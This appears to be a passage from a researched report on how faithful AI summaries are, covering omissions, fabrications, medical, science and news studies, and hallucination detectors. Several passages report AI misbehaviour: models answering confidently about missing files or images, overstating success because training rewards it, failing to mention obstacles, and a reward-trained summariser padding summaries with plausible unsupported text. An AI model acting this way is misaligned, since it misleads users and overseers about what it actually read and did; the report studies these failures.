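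Long meetings are an even more extreme case. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), an unmodified model's summaries of transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens were less than 1% as long as the transcripts. A method that processed each meeting in segments raised the average to 4.66%. A hundred tokens can't cover the decisions of a two-hour meeting and their conditions, though a longer summary isn't necessarily better.

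*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes how to look for omissions using the model's probabilities. The method changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the existing summary becomes. If "March" in the trial note became "May", a summary that gives March as the funding date should become much less likely, whereas one that doesn't mention funding should hardly be affected.

Training can also encourage a summariser to add things that are not in the document. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed a summariser rewarded when another program can use its summary to complete a task. Because many different documents can lead to the same correct answer, the summariser can earn the reward by writing plausible text that points to the answer, whether or not that text came from the document. To counter this, they add a second reward that is higher when the summary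 carries more information about the text the model has just read.

Some software summarizes a long document in parts, updating the summary as each new passage arrives. At each step, the model has only its previous summary and the next passage, so it can't recover a detail it has dropped unless the text repeats it. If a qualification had a 95% chance of being kept at each update, it would have about a 60% chance of remaining after ten. The final summary can therefore lack a qualification that the model would have kept if it had the whole document at once.

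### Example summaries that weren't faithful

Models learn to summarise partly from summaries that people wrote, and many of these contain information that isn't in the source. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the first sentence of each article serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put a person's full name, age or job in the opening sentence and don't repeat it. Maynez and colleagues found that about 77% of the XSum summaries they checked contained content that wasn't in the source.

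These pairs teach a model to include details that aren't in the source, as does the example summary whose writer added a twelve-week duration from memory. A model with this habit would add a duration, a location or the sponsor's name to its summary of the trial note.

Current assistants get much more varied training, and the habit seems to have weakened. When Liu and colleagues checked science news summaries against the source alone, all five models scored higher than the human writers, who had added background knowledge. So the models' summaries were more faithful to the source than the human summaries a developer might have used as examples.

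Example summaries can also teach a model to leave things out. QMSum is a collection of meeting transcripts with human-written summaries that are, on average, only 0.62% as long as the transcripts. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* argues that such short examples probably omit much of the content and do little to help a model learn to write informative summaries. A model trained to imitate them would learn to be brief but would see few examples of how to keep a decision together with its conditions.

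### Missing and cut-off documents

The worst departures occur when the model doesn't have the document. An upload may fail, or a scanned PDF may contain only page images that the software can't convert to text. The prompt then includes the request and perhaps a file name such as "pain_trial_results.pdf", but none of the contents. A summary usually follows a request for one in the model's training text, so a summary is still a likely continuation. The model can make up a drug, a placebo group and a fall in pain from the file name alone.

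*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed every image from the prompts and counted how often a model still answered confidently. Its earlier model o3 did so 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9%. OpenAI suggested that reasoning models can learn to claim success or overstate their confidence because training rewards it.

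The improvement was large, but the problem remains. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who isn't told that a file is missing has no reason to doubt the summary.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model had the file, either. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a study in which models answered questions about images they had never received. On medical tests, the models reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy from the text of the questions alone. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images, and it outperformed radiologists and every leading model they tested. Similarly, an assistant could correctly guess that a pain trial had a placebo group without reading any of the note.

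Partial documents are harder to notice than missing ones, because much of the summary will be right. Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can process at once, and software has to shorten anything longer. In the legal study, Dou and colleagues shortened documents by cutting text from the end. Gemma 3 27B can process 128,000 tokens, so it received at most about a quarter of the longest cases. Its checklist score fell from 53.8 for the shortest cases to 34.1 for the longest, a much steeper decline than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Part of the difference may be that Gemma uses long texts less well.

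Cutting the end off the trial note would do more damage than its length suggests. If the software kept only the first two sentences, the model would receive the number of adults, 212, and the 12% fall in pain, but not the comparison with placebo. Even a perfectly faithful model can't restore a qualification that the software removed. "Pain fell 12% among 212 adults who took a new drug" would be a reasonable summary of the text it received, except that it assumes all 212 took the drug.

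### Several documents at once

When a model summarises several documents, the summary can be faithful to one and contradict another. Suppose the user uploads the trial note and a later memo in which the sponsor moves the funding date to May. "Funding resumes in March" matches the note but is out of date. The model has to notice the conflict, work out which document is newer and tell the reader, which it wouldn't have to do if it were summarising only the note.

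Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that supported different answers. A good response had to mention both answers and the disagreement between them. GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model, scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. So it often failed to report both sides, even with only two short passages in the prompt.

The order of the documents can affect what a summary emphasises. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles. Whatever its position on abortion, an article was closer in meaning to the summary when it came first. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04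 on a similarity score that usually falls between 0 and 1.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal order effects in summaries of political news by models including Gemma 3 and Llama 3. That result is based on shared words. Ma found an effect only in a measure of meaning, with no significant effect on shared words or on an automatic score for factual consistency. A summary may therefore give slightly more weight to the first document without any individual sentence being less faithful, which would matter most to readers who want a balanced account of a dispute.

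In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) studied how errors in summaries change with the number of documents. They asked five models to summarise the information on a given topic in sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. On average, up to 45% of the points in the news summaries and up to 75% of those in the conversation summaries did not match anything in the human-checked list of relevant points. These figures include vague, repetitive and off-topic points as well as invented ones, so they are not fabrication rates. As the number of documents rose, the models missed more of the relevant points, but the share of unmatched points barely changed for most of them. Errors were also more common towards the end of the summaries.

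Belem and colleagues then asked about topics that the documents didn't cover, and told the models to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%. Both models are old, and GPT-5's result on the missing charts suggests that newer ones would do better. But the test resembles a common request, since someone who asks for a summary of the side effects in five trial reports assumes that the reports mention them.

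*Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of AI agents for legal work, found that GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell as the total length of the source documents grew. Giving the model a stored summary of each document to work from made almost no difference on average and didn't reduce the decline. The summaries lowered the success rate most in tasks that required the model to find, extract or compare specific facts, because it treated them as a replacement for the originals when it should have used them to find the right page.

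### Training or software

Training with cross-entropy loss gives a model learned associations that compete with the document, and teaches it to imitate unfaithful example summaries as readily as faithful ones. A better file reader would not fix either problem. Summarizing also requires leaving out some detail, as a person with a twelve-word limit would have to do. But Jeong and colleagues' analysis implies that a reward measuring only how useful a summary is can make it depart further from the document.

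Failed uploads and cut-off files are software faults, many of which developers can prevent. A program that extracts no text from a PDF could stop and report the problem before the model writes anything. If it doesn't, whether the model reports the problem depends on its training. When OpenAI removed the charts in its own test, o3 still gave confident answers. GPT-5 did this far less often than o3, which suggests that developers can train a model to report that something is missing.

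Position and length effects come from the model's design and training, but software can reduce them by sending the model less text or placing the relevant passage near the end. *Parthenon Law* attributes its improvements to procedures that make the model look up passages in the original documents and check its work against them, not to shorter text. These procedures add a comparison with the source, which next-token generation lacks.

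## What people found when they checked AI summaries at work

Doctors have done much of the work of comparing AI summaries with their sources, because writing summaries takes up a large part of their day and some hospitals already use AI to draft them. Other researchers have checked summaries of scientific papers and answers about the news. Nearly all the models tested in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and current models may do better or worse.

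### One hundred emergency visits

For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues randomly chose 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarize the doctor's note from each visit and instructed it not to include anything that wasn't in the note. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and the summaries were about 235. The researchers also tested the older GPT-3.5 for comparison.

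Two doctors training in emergency medicine compared each summary with its note and looked for three kinds of error. An inaccuracy contradicted the note, as "significantly more than placebo" contradicts the note about the drug trial. A hallucination was a detail, like "eight weeks", that the note neither gave nor contradicted. An omission left out information that the doctors considered relevant. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind.

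| Error | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

GPT-4 contradicted the notes far less often than GPT-3.5, but left out relevant information almost as often. A better model can copy test results more reliably, but it still has to select which ones to include.

Most of the fabrications in GPT-4's summaries filled in something missing from the notes. The hospital had removed identifying details from its notes before the study, which left blanks, some where a symptom or diagnosis belonged. In 15 of the 48 fabrications, GPT-4 wrote something plausible into a blank, such as "headache". In another 11 it described follow-up appointments with specialists that the note didn't mention, and in 7 it added advice about when to return to hospital, which discharge summaries usually contain.

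When Williams and colleagues stopped counting filled-in blanks and invented follow-up advice as errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Excluding the blanks is reasonable, since a doctor's working notes don't have them. The follow-up advice is harder to excuse because, although it was often medically sensible, a patient who reads about a rheumatology appointment may wait for one that nobody has booked.

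A senior doctor also rated how much harm each GPT-4 error could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, the model filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had raised a stroke alert, and another left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. Fabrications were the least harmful type of error on average, but the vertigo diagnosis was one of them, so a low average does not rule out a dangerous error in any one summary.

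The task was also easier than much hospital work. Each summary covered a single note, and the study left out long notes and patients who were admitted. A hospital stay can produce hundreds of notes by many people.

### The same model, measured by the sentence

A company developing AI note-taking software found a rate that looks far lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, again a June 2023 version, wrote medical notes from transcripts of consultations between doctors and patients, most of them mock consultations recorded for research. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

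Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcripts. The notes also wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

These percentages are shares of sentences, whereas the 42% in San Francisco is a share of whole summaries. The 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes average 0.42 per note. Some of those sentences contradicted the transcript, so the fair comparison is with the combined fabrications and inaccuracies in GPT-4's emergency summaries, which average 0.58 per summary. The two studies found fairly similar numbers of errors per document, and most of the gap between 42% and 1.47% comes from counting summaries in one study and sentences in the other.

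The omission rate of 3.45% looks small for a similar reason. Its denominator includes greetings, repetitions and small talk, which a good note should leave out. The doctors found an average of 3.8 omissions per note.

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations (unsupported sentences) were major, compared with 17% of the omissions, and they conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations.

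The most useful result was a drop in major errors between an early prompt and a later one. The researchers ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, usually changing the prompt or the order of steps. The early prompt warned the model that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100% accurate. The later one dropped the warning and gave more specific rules, such as recording important negative findings and writing "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a condition's status. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10, but several things changed at once, so it's unclear which of them helped.

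Another experiment had the model list the facts in the transcript before it wrote the note. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, possibly because the model could depart from the conversation both when it made the list and when it wrote the note.

The paper reports that its best prompts produced fewer errors than doctors make, but all of its authors worked for the company, Tortus AI. They also chose the best prompts using mostly the same 25 consultations they had used to improve them, so the prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations. The human error rate came from a different study with different judges. When clinicians in the company's own team wrote notes from transcripts, their notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI notes.

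### "Twelve percent of the time"

Epic has built AI summaries into the patient-record software that many hospitals use. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on one of these summary tools, which they had studied in a group of seven hospitals. They found that 11.79% of the individual claims in the summaries had no support. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reported this result in a way that is easy to misread as meaning that one summary in eight contained an invented detail.

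The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims, or about 60 per summary. Of these claims, 11.79% were unsupported, an average of about seven per summary. Unless the errors were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries had at least one.

However, software did most of the checking. Doctors reviewed its results for 295 claims from five summaries and agreed with 97%, disagreeing on about nine. If the same pattern held throughout, the true error rate could range from about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, to about 15%, if all nine were errors the software had missed. Five summaries are also too few to show whether the software works equally well for all kinds of patients.

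On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a summary can skip most of them and still keep most of the facts. But a reader can't tell from the summary whether the skipped notes were repetitive or contained the only mention of an allergy.

The summaries also varied in which facts they included. When the researchers regenerated summaries and compared 385 pairs, only 38% had the same meaning. Two doctors who opened the same record could therefore get different accounts of the patient.

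In the same study, 98% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 46% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Yesil Science interprets the 46% as a sign of distrust, but it could equally show too much trust, since the average summary contained seven unsupported claims.

Other evaluations of such tools found that missing information was the larger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of another summary tool in a multi-hospital system, reported this and noted that omissions are harder to detect than fabrications. It advises doctors to treat a summary as a starting point when time is short. In a small breast surgery trial, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians rated GPT-4o's chart summaries as clear and accurate overall,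 but they had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%.

### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors also forget things and make mistakes, often at the end of a long shift. A hospital considering AI summaries needs to know whether they are worse than the ones its doctors already write.

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from a Dutch university hospital. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) collected 292 summaries that doctors had written in one week of April 2025, then had an Epic tool based on GPT-4o write its own version of each. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which summary the AI had written.

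| Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Both reviewers would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Neither reviewer would trust it | 3.1% | 0% |

The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204, which probably explains why the AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. The totals were equal because the two scores were added together, although a missing treatment plan matters more to the next doctor than 80 extra words. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness, and half of those left out what had happened to the patient in hospital.

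The reviewers reported no hallucinations. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint on Epic's other tool, but the reviewers didn't have the patients' records. They could notice a statement that was medically implausible or contradicted the doctor's version, but they had little chance of noticing a false statement that was plausible, such as a follow-up appointment that nobody had made. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the full record. The ratings are therefore a realistic measure of how a summary comes across to its reader, but weak evidence of whether it is faithful to the record.

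A second study from San Francisco, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), used 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Twenty-two senior doctors reviewed an AI summary and a doctor's summary of each stay, again without knowing which was which. Overall quality was similar. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent, but they were less comprehensive and contained more errors, about 2.9 per summary compared with 1.8 for the doctors. *Researchers*, a trade report in Healthcare Innovation, described the two as comparable in its headline.

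In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested an Epic summarization tool on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physicians' drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Senior doctors who reviewed the notes then found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as AI drafts. Polished text seems to have made errors easier to miss. If the junior doctors had edited the AI drafts less because those drafts were better, the senior doctors should have found fewer inaccuracies in them.

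This affects how much weight to give reports from doctors who use these tools every day. At Stanford, doctors received AI drafts of discharge summaries that they could edit or ignore. They reported some omissions and inaccuracies, few hallucinations and a low risk of harm, according to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* in Healthcare Purchasing News. These doctors were treating the patients, so they knew far more about them than the Dutch reviewers did. But doctors can only report the errors they notice, and NYU's junior doctors missed a good many. The Stanford researchers concluded that such tools may be safe "with appropriate guardrails", as Hughes reported for the trade publication TechTarget.

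AI summaries are sometimes rated less readable than those written by people. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, compared AI and doctors' versions of the notes that accompany a patient from the emergency department to a ward. The AI notes scored lower on every measure. Their average score for correctness was 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.90 for the doctors' notes. The gap in readability was wider, at 4.00 compared with 4.64.

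Advocates of AI summaries most often cite an older result. Van Veen and colleagues had clinicians compare AI and expert summaries of radiology reports and other medical records. The AI version was as good in 45% of cases and better in 36%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers in this field. The documents were short and had a fairly fixed form, and the researchers had adapted the models to the task. Stony Brook University researchers instead tested care plans for patients leaving hospital, and Spangler (2026) reported in the newspaper *Newsday* that AI had beaten doctors by being simpler and more concise. Patients may well benefit from simpler plans, but those plans aren't necessarily faithful to their sources.

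Bednarczyk et al. (2025) reviewed 30 studies to ask whether AI outperforms experts at this work. Only two of the studies had tested a system on data from another institution or population, and only one had analysed the risk to patients. So the evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that readers often rate AI summaries of routine documents about as highly as doctors' summaries. It doesn't yet show that the AI summaries are equally faithful, because the studies with the most thorough error checks tended to find more errors in them.

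### Scientific findings that grow in the summary

The medical studies had no separate category for overgeneralisation, so their reviewers may have counted it under another heading or not at all. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked only for this error. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested the newest models in March 2025.

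Two researchers labelled each conclusion as restricted or generalised, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked a sample of 100 and mostly agreed. A conclusion counted as generalised if it referred to people in general rather than the people studied, moved the finding from the past tense into the present, or turned it into advice. For example, if the original finding was that pain fell among the patients who took a drug, "the drug reduces pain" and "doctors should consider the drug" would both count as generalised.

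Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the model was given a plain request and then when it was told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

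Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking of one, but they haven't tested that explanation, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to language models. It may matter more that the request didn't specify what would count as an inaccuracy. The medical notes improved when the prompt included specific rules, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest one for science, which is to report results in the past tense. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 also helped, reducing the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

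Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the study's best-known figure, that models produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from only one model, with the prompt that backfired. It is the 93 generalised summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already general. The same calculation gave between −1% and 20% for Claude models, whose summaries as a group didn't differ significantly from the originals.

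Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI and human summaries of 100 full medical articles. The human ones came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for doctors, and the AI ones came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Odds aren't probabilities, so the press release was wrong to describe this as "nearly five times as likely". If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the AI summaries, or a probability of 68%. The AI summaries would then contain generalised conclusions a little more than twice as often, which is still a large difference.

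The human writers were a demanding standard because they were specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the comparison might come out differently against press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

A stronger objection is that the test measures grammar. One summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it used the present tense to describe the shedding of a herpes virus after a first infection as "common", where the abstract had used the past tense. That change would mislead few readers. General statements are often justified, and the study didn't assess whether these were. Its figures therefore show how often summaries widened a claim, but only some of those changes would mislead anyone.

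One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

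Newer models mostly did worse than older ones in this study, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that people who rate answers during post-training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. This explanation fits the earlier evidence on preference training, but the study couldn't test it. Newer models did well on science news in the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, so the trend may not have continued, but that comparison didn't count changes of tense or scope.

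### News and government

In a February 2025 study, BBC staff gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to the BBC website and asked them questions about the news. This tested more than summarizing, although the study is often cited as a test of summaries. According to Techdirt's *BBC Study Finds "AI" Chatbots Routinely Incapable Of Basic News Synopses*, the staff found significant issues in just over half of the answers and clear factual errors in about a fifth. One answer in ten changed a quotation or made one up.

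To answer such a question, an assistant has to find the right articles, choose between old and new ones, summarise them and cite them correctly. A mistake at any of these steps counts against the answer. If an assistant relies on an outdated article, its answer can be wrong even if it summarises that article faithfully. The results are a fair guide to the risk of errors when people ask an assistant about the news, but they overstate the risk when it summarises an article the user has pasted in.

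The rate of misrepresentation also varied by assistant. Peters and Chin-Yee quote the BBC's figures as 15% for ChatGPT, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. The models behind all four have changed several times since then.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union published a larger version of the study, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading citation, appeared in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%. A summary of a single supplied document would mostly avoid the problems with sources, which were the most common serious fault.

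In December 2024, Apple's software for condensing news alerts displayed a false summary on people's phones, which said that Luigi Mangione, who had been arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. This was a purer example of a summarising error, because the software didn't need to search for anything and the whole source was a few lines long.

Governments have published less about their own tools. The UK Home Office tested one that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported that the tool saved officials 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript and were removed from the pilot. Removing them was right in a live trial, but it means the time saved doesn't reflect the cases where the tool failed. Officials often look for inconsistencies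 in an applicant's story, so a summary that drops a date or merges two events could seriously harm the applicant's case.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table brings together the main error rates. "Assistants" means ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as they were in early 2025.

| Study | Model | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Fabrication | 42% of summaries |
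| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Omission | 47% of summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Contradiction | 10% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Fabrication or contradiction | 1.47% of sentences in the notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Omission | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Epic tool (2026 study) | Unsupported claim | 11.79% of claims, judged by software |
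| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Very incomplete | 6.8% of summaries |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 | Overgeneralisation | 26–73% more summaries than abstracts |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Claude 2, 3.5 and 3.7 | Overgeneralisation | −1% to 20% more summaries than abstracts |
| BBC | Assistants | Factual error | About 20% of answers |

Omissions were more common than fabrications in both studies that counted the two separately. Overgeneralisation may be more common than either in summaries of research, but none of these studies measured all three on the same documents.

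*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives the range of hallucination rates reported for medical summaries as 1.47% to 61.6%. The middle of that range isn't a typical rate, because the reported rates don't all measure the same thing. For example, an average of the 42% and 1.47% figures would be meaningless, since one counts summaries and the other counts sentences. Even two rates per summary can differ only because of length, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error.

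The studies' definitions of errors also overlap. A made-up follow-up appointment counts as a hallucination in the San Francisco study. It would have lowered the correctness score in the Dutch study if a reviewer had noticed it, and Peters and Chin-Yee wouldn't have counted it. Reviewers who have the source will find errors that reviewers without it can't. They are less likely to agree about omissions than about contradictions, because deciding what a summary should have included is partly a matter of taste.

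Each rate applies to a particular model with a particular prompt. Asgari and colleagues kept the model and nearly all of the consultations the same but changed the instructions and the steps, and the number of major hallucinations in 25 notes ranged from 1 to 25.

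## Software that checks a summary, and the error rates it reports

In the study of Epic's summary tool, software did most of the checking. People are too slow to check thousands of summaries every time a developer releases a model, so researchers and companies use detectors, programs that check whether a source supports a summary or a claim in it. The best-known rankings of models by summary errors come from detectors, which also make mistakes.

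### Classifiers that score support

A classifier takes the source and the summary and outputs one number, usually between 0 (unsupported) and 1 (fully supported). Its developers train it only for this task, on pairs of texts that people or other models have labelled. HHEM-2.1-Open, a free detector from the software company Vectara, has only 110 million weights, so it can score thousands of summaries with little computation.

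Many classifiers grew out of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A good classifier should give "Pain fell 12% over eight weeks among those who took the drug" a low score when comparing it with the trial note, because nothing in the note implies eight weeks. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues were the first to apply the method to summaries, in 2019, and found that the standard training examples transferred poorly. Developers have since trained classifiers on examples closer to the task. MiniCheck's developers, for instance, had GPT-4 write examples that contained errors.

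The typical failure comes from reducing a whole summary to one score. If nineteen of twenty sentences match the source, the score can still be high, and it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. A classifier may also miss kinds of error that were rare in its training examples.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can also do the checking. Commonly, software prompts a model to split the summary into claims, then gives the judge model the source and a claim and prompts it to decide whether the source supports the claim. The software then reports the share of supported claims, or flags the whole summary if any claim is unsupported. The faithful sentence about the trial would become three claims: the trial enrolled 212 adults, pain fell 12% among those who took the drug, and the difference from placebo was not statistically significant.

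Checking claims separately misses errors that depend on how they fit together. A summary containing only "Pain fell 12% among those who took the drug" passes because that claim passes, although it misleads without the comparison with placebo.

A judge can instead read the whole summary at once, but its scores may be too high. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had people and a judge called G-Eval rate the faithfulness of summaries from five systems. G-Eval gave every system between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while the human averages ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. It also scored one system slightly above GPT-5, though people had rated that system well below GPT-5.

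### Disagreement between runs

Some detectors run the model several times on the same prompt and look for differences, instead of comparing the summary with the source. The theory is that a model will repeat what it has a basis for and vary what it makes up. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a generated text with several more versions from the same model and gives each sentence a score, which is worse when the other versions don't support the sentence.

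Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure called semantic entropy. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement, and then calculates

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the runs in group $k$. If eight of ten summaries say that funding resumes in March and two say May, the entropy is 0.50. If the ten give five different durations for the trial, two summaries each, it is 1.61. If all ten agree, it is zero.

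But the entropy is also zero when all ten summaries contain the same mistake. If a learned association is so strong that the model gives the wrong wording a probability of 0.99 on each run, there is about a 90% chance that all ten summaries will contain the error and the detector will not flag it. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because greedy decoding produces nearly the same summary on every run. Repeated errors are also why answering every SimpleQA question twice still left some wrong answers.

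The method can also raise false alarms. Two faithful summaries may differ because they chose different facts, as regenerated summaries from Epic's tool often did. It also takes a lot of computation, since every check needs several extra summaries.

Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a web page that collects test results, lists a March 2026 comparison of hallucination detectors. Of the answers SelfCheckGPT flagged, 84.3% contained a hallucination, but it flagged only 14.3% of all the answers that contained one. Vectara's detector raised no false alarms and found 26.9%. The best method listed, RT4CHART, found 71.8%, and 84.5% of its flags were correct. On this test, a clean result from either of the better-known detectors, SelfCheckGPT and Vectara's, was weak evidence that an answer was free of hallucinations, because both missed most of the answers that contained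 them.

### Finding omissions

All of these methods check what the summary contains. A summary of the trial note that read only "A trial enrolled 212 adults" would get a high score from a classifier, pass a judge and probably vary little between runs. To find an omission, a detector also needs a list of what the summary should have included.

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built such lists for 1,800 conversations, including medical consultations, meetings and customer service chats. Gemini 3 Pro extracted the key facts from each conversation and then reviewed its own list. If it rejected a fact, the fact went back on the list only if two of the researchers agreed. A judge then checked which key facts appeared in each summary, and separately whether the conversation supported each claim in the summary.

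A ranking based on faithfulness alone would miss a large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The two models were almost equally faithful, with 96.3% and 96.4% of their claims supported, but GPT-4o's summaries contained 59.6% of the key facts and GPT-5's contained 81.7%.

Key-fact lists depend on someone's view of what matters. The researchers agreed only moderately on the disputed facts, and they were not summarising for a particular reader, such as an investor who needs to know about the postponed funding.

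### How often detectors are right

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with human labels. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the percentage of faithful ones that it passes. A detector that flags everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

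*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on hard cases. It used ten models' summaries from Vectara's collection, selecting articles whose summaries five detectors often disagreed about. Eleven annotators labelled 660 summaries, calling an addition "benign" if the source lacked it but general knowledge supported it, "unwanted" if it was clearly wrong or unfounded, and "questionable" if people might reasonably differ.

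The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 57%. These scores are low largely because the test summaries were chosen from cases where detectors disagreed. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so on a set made up entirely of such cases their accuracies must average 50%, however good they are on ordinary summaries.

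The human labels were also uncertain. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, but remained low on borderline cases.

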